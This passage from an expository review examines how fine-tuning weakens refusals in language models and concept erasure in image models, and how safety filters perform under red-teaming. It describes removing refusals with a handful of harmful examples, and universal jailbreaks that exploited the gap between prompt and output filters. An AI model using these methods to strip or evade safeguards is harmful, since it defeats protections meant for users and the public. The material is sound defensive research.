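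That is much better than most of the defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study did, but the result comes from one attack on one small model, and the people who built the defense designed the attack. An automated attacker that spread a request over several turns of conversation and adjusted to the answers succeeded against RASA about 80% of the time. After the researchers extended RASA to conversations, the attacker still succeeded 45% to 55% of the time.

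Like SafeSteer, RASA depends on an existing ability to refuse, so its results don't show what a few hundred examples can teach by themselves. Kumar and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they began with versions of the models with the built-in refusals removed. They used several thousand pairs of answers, and a fifth of the attacks still succeeded against models trained with their best method. With half the data, that method did worse on Qwen3-8B than ordinary training on the full set. A model trained from the same starting point on a few hundred pairs would probably be easier to attack, at least if it had to refuse an equally wide range of requests.

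## Tests of whether restrictions survive fine-tuning

The attacks in the previous section changed only the prompt, but fine-tuning can weaken a restriction for every later prompt. This can happen by accident, for example when a company trains a chat model on its own documents and the model loses some of its refusals. Some people also fine-tune a model specifically to remove its refusals.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

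In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a dataset affect a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a downloadable chat model, separately on six datasets, then attacked each version with three automated methods, allowing five attempts per attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% |
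| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first collection | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second collection | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The four harmless datasets made little difference. The percentages are based on 80 test requests per attack, so even the rise for law and cybersecurity is only seven more successes in 240, which could be chance. Pandey and colleagues stopped each training run when the model's error fell to a fixed level, and longer training might have done more damage. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the effect of the harmful datasets.

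Across the six datasets, attacks succeeded more often when the prompts were more toxic (a rank correlation of 0.71) and when the answers were more toxic (0.70) or longer (0.71). They succeeded less often when the answers had a more varied vocabulary (−0.71). Answers in the harmful datasets were both toxic and long, so six datasets are too few to show which feature mattered. A further analysis attributes 93% of the effect of toxic prompts to changes in the model's activations, but it has the same limitation.

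Other experiments found larger accidental losses. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, started with a version of Llama 3 8B that complied with 1.5% of plainly worded malicious instructions. Fine-tuning it on school mathematics problems raised the rate to 7.6%, while fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 18.5% and on summaries of conversations to 30.9%. Mistral 7B started at 23.6% and ended between 29.4% and 45.2%. The loss therefore depends on both the task and the model, and a developer can't assume that harmless data is safe to train on.

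It is unclear why harmless data has this effect. *Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the changes that different data would make to Llama 3 8B with the changes that safety training makes. In the first half of the network, mathematics problems pushed the weights against safety, as harmful answers did. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the changes from training on a user's data with those from training on refusals, and found practically no conflict when the data was harmless. The cosine similarity was 0.02, where −1 means exactly opposite directions, and it fell to −0.16 when all the data was harmful. *Jailbreak to Protect* looked only at the earlier layers, and a conflict there might not show up in a figure for the whole network.

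### Fine-tuning meant to remove refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately remove a model's refusals cheaply. According to Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service was enough to compromise one of the company's chat models, and it cost less than $0.20.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on 100 harmful questions with answers. Compliance with malicious instructions rose from 1.5% to 95.5% for Llama 3 8B, and to almost 99% for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning can also weaken restrictions when harmful examples are a small part of the dataset. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples, 5% of which were harmful. It then gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful requests.

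Microsoft reported in 2026 that fine-tuning with one prompt was enough to remove the safeguards of 15 language models, and that ten prompts were enough for a safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image model's rate of harmful pictures on sexual prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90% after training on 200 prompts. It reports a similar effect for ten prompts but gives no figure. The starting rate of 56% means that this restriction was weak before anyone tried to remove it. Microsoft advises developers to test safety whenever they adapt a model.

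Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 examples to reduce harmful answers substantially. Removing refusals can evidently take much less data than teaching them.

### Why so little data is enough

Part of the explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues (2025) with first describing this weakness, known as shallow alignment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces it to the way a model learns from a written refusal. Training minimizes

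L = −Σ log p(y_t | request, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where y_t is the refusal's t-th token and p is the probability the model gives it after the request and the earlier tokens. Suppose a model gives the opening word "Sorry" a probability of 1%, but gives each later word 90% once the refusal has begun. The opening then adds 4.6 to the sum and each later word only 0.1. Training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is about ten times as strong on the opening word as on any later one. The rest of the refusal teaches the model little, because the model could already continue a refusal that someone else had started.

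Fine-tuning can therefore undo much of this training by changing the same few tokens. Once a reply begins like an answer, the model tends to continue it as one. Qi and colleagues built a defense that limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on database queries raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 15.4%, but only to 3.3% with the defense. This suggests that changes to the opening tokens accounted for most of the increase in that case.

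Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites findings that 50 attention heads mediate safety in Llama models, and that as few as 5% of neurons can account for over 90% of the causal effect. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Copying more of these layers sometimes made the model refuse less, so the layers depend on one another and changing one can disrupt the others.

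*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that safety is spread across many weights. After a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on a harmless task, an average of 53.8% of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks succeeded. Freezing the 10% of weights most relevant to safety lowered this to 34.0%, and freezing half of all the weights lowered it to 18.4%. The two views are compatible, because a few components can produce refusals while many weights affect the signals that reach them.

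The other part of the explanation is that safety training suppresses abilities without removing them. When Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction, the models that complied still had the knowledge to answer, so fine-tuning doesn't need to teach them anything new about the forbidden subject. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports similar evidence for image models. After concept erasure, suitable starting noise could still lead a model to produce a picture of the erased concept, and such pictures remained plausible outputs.

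### Erased concepts that return

Ordinary fine-tuning can also reverse concept erasure. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on randomly chosen images of the same general kind that excluded the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities.

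| Erasure method | Erased celebrities recognized, before | After fine-tuning | Unsafe pictures, before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 54.7% | 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 31.7% | 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 31.9% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | – | – |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1% | 0.4% | 64.9% | 67.0% |

Unified Concept Editing held up very well for celebrities. It also changed little on unsafe content, but about 65% of those pictures were already unsafe before fine-tuning, so there was little erasure left to lose. SDD is the self-distillation method that Kim, Jung and colleagues combined with human labels to restrict nudity. Here it was used without human labels, and on unsafe content it damaged the model too badly to test. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used it to erase three kinds of object, the objects appeared in none of the pictures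 before fine-tuning and in 35.5% afterwards. This discouraging result is the closest available evidence about erasure taught with a few hundred judgments.

After fine-tuning, some erased concepts even appeared in response to prompts for something else. For example, a prompt for an airplane, which the researchers had not erased, could produce an automobile, which they had. Four of the seven methods had this problem in at least one test.

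Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear diffusion model, that some of the erased concept must return whenever fine-tuning changes the model in directions that overlap with those that erasure removed. The effect can be large even when the overlap is small, because a weak push can move the weights a long way in directions where the training objective is nearly flat.

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) fine-tuned models that had concepts erased from them. They did this in ten stages, beginning with the images closest in meaning to the erased concept. In models erased with one version of ESD, golf balls returned after only 50 images, while Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth checkpoint. Neither returned in models erased with Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. The researchers suggest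 that a style is harder to recover because it depends on many parts of the network.

They also tested a hardening step, which takes about six minutes after erasure. It continues the erasure but avoids changes that would affect chosen similar-looking concepts, such as pearls and marbles when the erased concept is a golf ball. With this step, Van Gogh's style no longer counted as having returned, because a classifier recognized it in at most 28.6% of pictures, just under the 30% threshold. Golf balls still came back, but at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. The step constrains only the developer's own training, so it can't guarantee what a user's later fine-tuning will do. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defense, takes about two hours. It simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the model to lose related harmless concepts if someone tries to bring back the erased one.

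Fine-tuning on even a few pictures with no apparent connection to the erased concept can weaken the restriction. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased the concept of guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog. The table shows how often guns appeared with plain prompts and one kind of adversarial prompt.

| Erasure method | Plain prompts, before | After fine-tuning | Adversarial prompts, before | After fine-tuning |
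|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| ResAlign (2025) | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (2026) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

ResAlign and SHACE are both designed to survive fine-tuning. ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure. Li, Xiong and colleagues' own method, SHACE, first finds 30 attention heads that change little during fine-tuning on unrelated subjects. It leaves those heads unchanged and erases elsewhere, on the theory that later training tends to pull stable heads back to their original behavior.

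Their own comparison only partly supports this theory. With no heads protected, the rate for plain prompts rose from 0% to 34%. With 30 randomly chosen heads protected, it rose from 2% to 4%, which is no worse than SHACE. Choosing stable heads helped mainly against adversarial prompts, where the random version failed 42% of the time after fine-tuning. Most of the benefit for plain prompts may therefore come from changing fewer heads, regardless of which ones.

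These defenses address fine-tuning that undoes a restriction by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other methods that erase concepts by changing a model's weights can generally guarantee that a concept will stay erased if someone trains the model on pictures of it.

### Restoring and preserving refusals with a few examples

A small amount of data can restore refusals as well as remove them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten rounds on a single harmful request paired with a short refusal.

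| Model | Complied at first | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

An algorithm chose this example from 256 candidates, whose refusals Llama-2-7B-Chat had written. A random example might work less well. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many. Llama's 0.0% on 330 test requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%.

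Zhang and colleagues found that the changes needed for safety lie in a small number of directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so one example can reverse much of the damage. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning had suppressed the ability to refuse without removing it. Mistral recovered to 16.4%, not far below where it began, so the result is better evidence about repairing refusals than about teaching them to a model that never had them.

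SafeGrad protects refusals during the fine-tuning itself. At each step, it computes one gradient from the user's data, g_user, and another from a small set of harmful prompts, g_align. A gradient is a list of numbers that determines how training will change each weight. If the product g_user · g_align is negative, the user's data would make the model less safe, and SafeGrad replaces g_user with

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) · g_align

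SafeGrad subtracts the part of the user's gradient that opposes safety and keeps the rest. It then adds the alignment gradient, g_align, which pulls the model's probabilities on the harmful prompts toward those of the original model.

Yi and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on user data containing 10% harmful examples, a model gave unsafe answers to 51.0% of harmful requests. SafeGrad with 20 safety prompts lowered this to 3.5%, and using 200 prompts brought no further improvement. SafeGrad needs few prompts because it compares the model's whole probability distribution with the original model's. With ten examples, training only on written refusals left 31.5% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.6% for the full method.

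Yi and colleagues also tested the approach of Bianchi and colleagues, which mixes safety examples into the training data. With 100 such examples, the unsafe rate was 3.1% when 5% of the user's data was harmful but 37.5% when 25% was. SafeGrad's rates were 3.3% and 4.2%. It hardly reduced accuracy on the user's task, but used nearly four times the computing resources of ordinary fine-tuning.

Other defenses require more preparation. Ham and colleagues attach an add-on during fine-tuning that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Because the model already complies, harmful examples in the user's data change it little. After fine-tuning, they remove this add-on and merge in a second one that strengthens refusals. The method assumes the provider has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests for training the add-ons.

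Kim and colleagues freeze combinations of weights rather than individual weights. They choose the combinations using the model's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals, which concentrates the safety-related information in fewer numbers. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the average attack success rate after mathematics training from 20.8% to 6.9%, while task accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%. Two earlier defenses were slightly safer but left accuracy below 20%, so they protected refusals largely by preventing the model from learning the task. The researchers counted any reply that didn't open with a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which may overstate the harm.

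### Who has to apply the repair

Whoever controls the fine-tuning has to apply these defenses. In Yi and colleagues' scenario, a customer uploads data, and a company trains the model and keeps the weights on its own computers. The company can use SafeGrad whether or not the customer wants it, and can test the model or add a safety example before anyone uses it. The customer can undo the repair only by submitting more data.

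Whoever fine-tunes a downloadable model decides whether to preserve its refusals. A business that wants to keep them can run SafeGrad or train on a safety example afterwards, so these methods still help prevent accidental loss. Someone who wants to remove the refusals will skip both. If the developer applied a repair before release, that person can fine-tune the model again, as many times as they like and without being monitored.

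### Guidance and filters after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an image model doesn't change its filter or the reward model that guides it. If the host keeps them running, they continue to work even after fine-tuning accidentally weakens the model's own restrictions. But they may work less well, because the fine-tuned model can produce pictures unlike those they were trained on.

Guidance and filters also have more malign pictures to stop if fine-tuning makes the model produce more of them. Yoon and colleagues' guidance reduced the share of pictures with stray text from 23.7% to 1.24%, which divides the odds of a malign picture by about 25. If fine-tuning raised the unguided share to 90% and guidance still divided the odds by 25, about 27% of the guided pictures would be malign. A filter that misses 5% of malign pictures would let through about 1.2 per hundred pictures generated at the original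 rate and 4.5 at the higher one. A host that tested these safeguards only on the original model would underestimate how many malign pictures get past them after such fine-tuning.

Erasure and trained refusals are slightly harder to remove from a downloaded model than guidance and filters, because removing them takes at least a little training data. The order is reversed on a hosted service that offers fine-tuning, where a customer may be able to weaken a trained refusal by uploading data but can't switch off the host's filter.

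## Classifier filters under red-teaming and in deployed systems

The value of a filter that survives fine-tuning depends on how much malign content it misses and how much harmless content it blocks.

### Prompt filters, output filters and thresholds

A prompt filter checks the request before the model runs, which avoids spending compute on forbidden output. But it has to predict what the model will produce, and the same prompt can lead to different pictures. The ambiguous prompt that Schramowski and colleagues tested produced nudity in about a third of pictures, so a prompt filter could only block every attempt or none. An output filter checks the finished picture or text, so it can catch nudity that nobody requested, but only after the host has spent the compute to generate it.

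Most filters calculate a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold. Suppose an output filter scores 10,000 pictures from 0 to 1, and 100 of them are harmful. The numbers in this table are invented to show the trade-off.

| Threshold | Malign pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked | Share of blocked pictures that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99 | 52% |
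| 0.2 | 2 | 495 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.2 blocks 28 more harmful images, but also 485 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile when filtering out instructions for making a weapon, but not when filtering out stray text.

False alarms matter even more when malign content is rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 pictures were malign, a threshold of 0.5 would block nine of them and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked pictures would be harmless.

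Changing a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Researchers therefore often compare filters at thresholds that give the same refusal rate. They run each filter on ordinary requests and set its threshold at the score that, say, only 0.1% of them exceed. A few hundred harmless examples are too few for this, since on average only 0.3 of 300 would exceed the threshold. But these examples hardly need human labels, because almost all ordinary requests are harmless.

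### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion's developers published the code of its image checker in 2022 but didn't explain how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. The checker uses CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to turn each finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers e that represents its content. It then compares e with the embeddings c₁ to c₁₇ of 17 written concepts, using the cosine similarity

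cos(e, c_i) = (e · c_i) / (‖e‖ ‖c_i‖)

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, and the checker withholds the picture if any similarity exceeds its threshold. If a picture is close to one of three other "special care" concepts, the checker lowers the thresholds for the 17 but doesn't withhold the picture for that reason alone.

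The developers had published the concepts only as embeddings. Rando and colleagues recovered the words for 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 referred to nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts referred to children. The checker had no concepts for violence or gore to compare pictures with, so it let through violent pictures, including some of children, and no change of threshold could have fixed this.

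The checker can also miss nudity that is only one detail among many, because it compares the picture as a whole. It blocked harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit in 8 of 15 attempts, but in none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

A developer can build such a filter with hardly any human labels, because CLIP already recognizes many concepts and the developer has to supply only the phrases and the thresholds. But the filter inherits CLIP's odd associations and any gaps in the developer's list. The checker's developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues argued that the secrecy did more harm, because it kept people who built on the model from noticing that they needed another filter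 for violence.

### Image classifiers on AI-made pictures

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the Stable Diffusion checker and seven other classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, roughly half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-made pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures. Their agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, was close to that of the annotators who labelled nudity for Kim, Jung and colleagues.

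They scored each classifier with

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are malign, and recall is the share of malign pictures that the classifier flags. An F1 score of 1 means the classifier flags every malign picture and no others. In the invented example above, the filter with a threshold of 0.5 has a recall of 90% but a precision of only 48%, so its F1 score is 0.62.

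The table shows F1 scores for sexual content. GPT-4V was OpenAI's general-purpose model for text and images, and the other four are smaller, specialized classifiers.

| Classifier | Pictures used to train it | F1, pictures from the web | F1, AI-made pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | None beyond CLIP's | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | From the web | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | From the web | 0.650 | 0.596 |
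| MultiHeaded | AI-made | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, trained on real pictures, did worse on AI-made ones. MultiHeaded showed the opposite pattern. These results support labelling the output of the generator that the filter will guard, as Yoon and colleagues did for most of their tasks. They also mean a filter may need new labels when the developer replaces the generator.

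Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the AI-made pictures the classifiers missed were in an artistic style or were grids of several small pictures. To test whether these features caused the mistakes, they made 153 altered versions of 17 harmful photographs that the classifiers had recognized. The classifiers generally recognized fewer of the altered versions as the artistic style became stronger or the grid contained more pictures. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to disputed cases such as nudity in paintings.

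When researchers use NudeNet to test a restriction, as Kim, Jung and colleagues did, its mistakes can also distort the restriction's measured success, especially if the restriction changes the style of the pictures.

Classifiers also did better on sexual and shocking content, where the average F1 score was close to 0.8, than on hate, harassment and self-harm, where it was below 0.6. In the hate category, a specialized classifier called Q16 missed 30.6% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%.

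In 2024, Qu and colleagues considered GPT-4V impractical for checking large numbers of images, because 1,000 took 50 minutes and cost about $20. By 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its image generator with a model of the same general type.

Qu and colleagues also tested attacks in which someone with the classifier's weights makes tiny changes to a picture. NudeNet, a classifier trained from scratch, was among the easiest to fool. Classifiers built on pretrained networks resisted the attacks better, although they can inherit weaknesses from those networks. Most classifiers were also easier to fool with AI-made pictures than with real ones. Fine-tuning an openly available vision-language model on the researchers' own labelled pictures, many of them AI-made, improved both its accuracy and its resistance to such changes.

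### A filter taught from one attack per strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) is the filter experiment closest to the small-budget work on images and refusals. It studied how well a developer could block a new kind of language model jailbreak after seeing only one example. It used six existing attack strategies, including ciphers, fictional or technical framing, and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually.

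For each strategy, the defender observed one successful attack. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants that imitated this attack but asked for other harmful things. The researchers used these variants to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a prompt filter from Meta that already recognized many harmful requests. The training set contained equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, about 5,000 or 6,000 of each, depending on which chat model the filter guarded. The researchers then adjusted the threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training data as before.

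They tested the filter with the chat models GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On new requests that used the six known strategies, fine-tuning reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240. On altered versions of the strategies, such as those with a different code or a longer prompt, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

Each test used 100 harmful requests per strategy, so even a perfect result for one strategy on one model would be consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the reduction in the average, but protection against any single strategy is less certain than one might infer from the factor of 240.

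If a person confirmed each observed attack, that would take at most six human judgments. The experiment used none, because software generated the attacks and a language model judged which ones had succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognize a successful attack after the fact, which in practice may require reviewing many conversations.

Most of the final improvement came from the machine-made variants. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard only on the observed attacks, repeated to match the size of the full training set, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the known and altered strategies. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. The difference came from the variety of the examples, not their number, which fits what Liang and colleagues found for refusals. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often when the most capable model wrote the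 variants than when the least capable one did.

The pretrained guard also contributed, although Peng and colleagues didn't test an untrained network to measure how much. They did compare it with other defenses built from the same observed attacks and variants. One searched prompts for telltale text patterns and cut the success rate of the known strategies by a factor of more than 15, but it did much worse on the altered ones. A simple classifier built on general-purpose text embeddings also lost protection against the altered strategies. The two defenses that used Llama Guard kept more of their protection than either of these, probably because Llama Guard had already learned to recognize harm in many forms.

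Fine-tuning only slightly increased how often the guard refused ordinary prompts. Those prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied harmless prompts for the fine-tuning. The guard could refuse other harmless prompts more often, especially ones that resemble attacks.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies themselves and did not revise them in response to what the new filter blocked. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it. A developer could respond by repeating the process, but each new attack would work until someone noticed it. Rapid response is therefore better suited to restrictions where one failure does little harm, such as a ban on insults, than to those where a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

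### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has put far more data and testing into its filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trains them from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. For example, the constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

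A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every subject on the list. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them or combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generates new attacks. The training data also include harmless text from contractors. As in Rapid Response, machines generate most of the examples. People contribute mainly by writing the rules, so the large budget goes to synthetic data, computing and red-teaming, and not necessarily to human labels.

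The system uses one filter on the user's prompt and another on the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the output filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold. The user may therefore see the beginning of an answer before the filter blocks it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants could only send prompts. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). No participant got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that the unguarded model gave. When the researchers required about the same level of detail, no participant succeeded on more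 than six.

One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the content correctly. A mistake in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this problem.

The early version also refused many more harmless requests than later ones. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and ran automated tests with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. The filters increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. But red-teamers spent their thousands of hours on the early version, so their results don't show that a system with so few false alarms could withstand the same effort.

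### Later breaks and a cheaper system

Red-teamers found universal jailbreaks against a later version of the two-filter system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four that obtained answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The red-teamers estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average.

The successful attacks exploited the use of separate filters for prompts and outputs. The output filter saw the answer without the request, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own. The prompt filter could miss a harmful request whose parts looked harmless separately. Such attacks can also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two of them lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% respectively. The large difference between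 the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This exchange classifier was more expensive, so they then built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a better one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of the guarded model itself. It calculates

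p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t contains the model's activations at token t, W and b are numbers set by training, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model has already computed the activations in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no cost.

In a trial on real users' conversations, the probe passed about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. The system then averaged the two scores for those conversations, giving the probe's score slightly more weight. Combining the scores works well because the two tend to make different mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same attacks.

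Unlike a completely separate filter, the probe may need retraining after a host fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the model's activations.

The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack is one that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming queries | Real requests refused | Computing cost, compared with two filters |
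|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is very large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because red-teamers found so few high-risk attacks. If the final system were only as robust as the original two filters, red-teamers would find an average of 3.7 such attacks in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as robust as the cascade without the probe, they would find one or none almost half the time. The comparison is even less certain because the test questions, rewards and guarded models changed between some of the tests.

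Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that worked on all eight questions. The cascade without the probe had also passed this test in Anthropic's reward program, but experts outside the program still found universal jailbreaks for it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this took substantial effort and automated tools.

These rates per query are not comparable with the 1.3% in Rapid Response, which is how often finished attacks worked. Anthropic counted how often people found a broadly useful attack among all their attempts, most of which failed. Anthropic's results show that a filter for a narrow set of subjects can make attacks slow and difficult to find while refusing very few ordinary requests, but not that a filter trained on six examples would withstand similar effort.

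### Filters in deployed image generators

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) compares the image generator's output with and without its safeguards. OpenAI used prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures, and 685 of the 3,112 pictures generated broke its rules. The safeguards caught 658 of these and missed 27, so the share of all generated pictures that broke the rules and would reach a user fell from 22% to 0.87%.

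OpenAI used a different test for version 2.5, released in September. On that test, the older version 2.0 had an unsafe-picture rate of 1.64%, nearly twice the April figure, and the larger of the two 2.5 models had a rate of 1.09%. The new prompts may have been harder, or OpenAI may have judged the pictures differently, but either way the rate depends on the test as well as the generator. The table shows results for some of the subjects.

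| Subject | Prompts blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of these two outcomes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |
| All subjects | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |

The last column would be the filters' recall if every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture. Some would probably have produced safe ones, so the true recall may be lower. Even so, the safeguards seem to have worked much better against sexual content than against pictures that help with wrongdoing. A picture that helps with fraud may be harder to recognize than nudity because it can look like an ordinary document.

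Some of the percentages rest on very few failures. The figures for sexual content are consistent with one unsafe picture getting through in 193 prompts, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 2.9%. The larger model had no failures on extremism, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts, which would leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 7%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures between versions 2.0 and 2.5 was statistically significant.

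Unlike the GPT-4o addendum from OpenAI (2025), the system card for version 2.5 gives no over-refusal rate, so its figures don't show how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked.

The prompts in these tests were fixed, so nobody adjusted them after seeing what the filters blocked. *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), by the security company Mindgard, describes how ChatGPT's safeguards could fail to stop sexualized pictures of real people. Mindgard discovered this serious weakness in January 2026, outside OpenAI's tests, and informed OpenAI later that month. According to the security news site CybersecAsia, the BBC reported that slight changes to harmless prompts could still produce graphic violence and sexualized pictures after OpenAI had added safeguards.

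Such reports prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show how common it is without a count of unsuccessful attempts. They also provide little evidence about filters trained on a few hundred labels. OpenAI combines refusals, several filters and filtered training data, and it retrains its safeguards on problems it finds after release, so an outsider can't tell how many human judgments went into the system or which part of it failed. A small filter for watermarks might fail less often than this system because its task is easier, but a small filter meant to cover everything OpenAI forbids would probably fail more often.

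## Concept erasure under red-teaming

Concept erasure works inside the image model, and the developer usually supplies only the concept's name and no human labels. People can ask for a concept such as nudity in many other words, and erasure based on the name may not cover them.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept. It keeps an unchanged copy of the model and trains the edited one so that its noise estimate for the concept's name moves toward

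ε(x_t; no prompt) − η · [ε(x_t; name) − ε(x_t; no prompt)]

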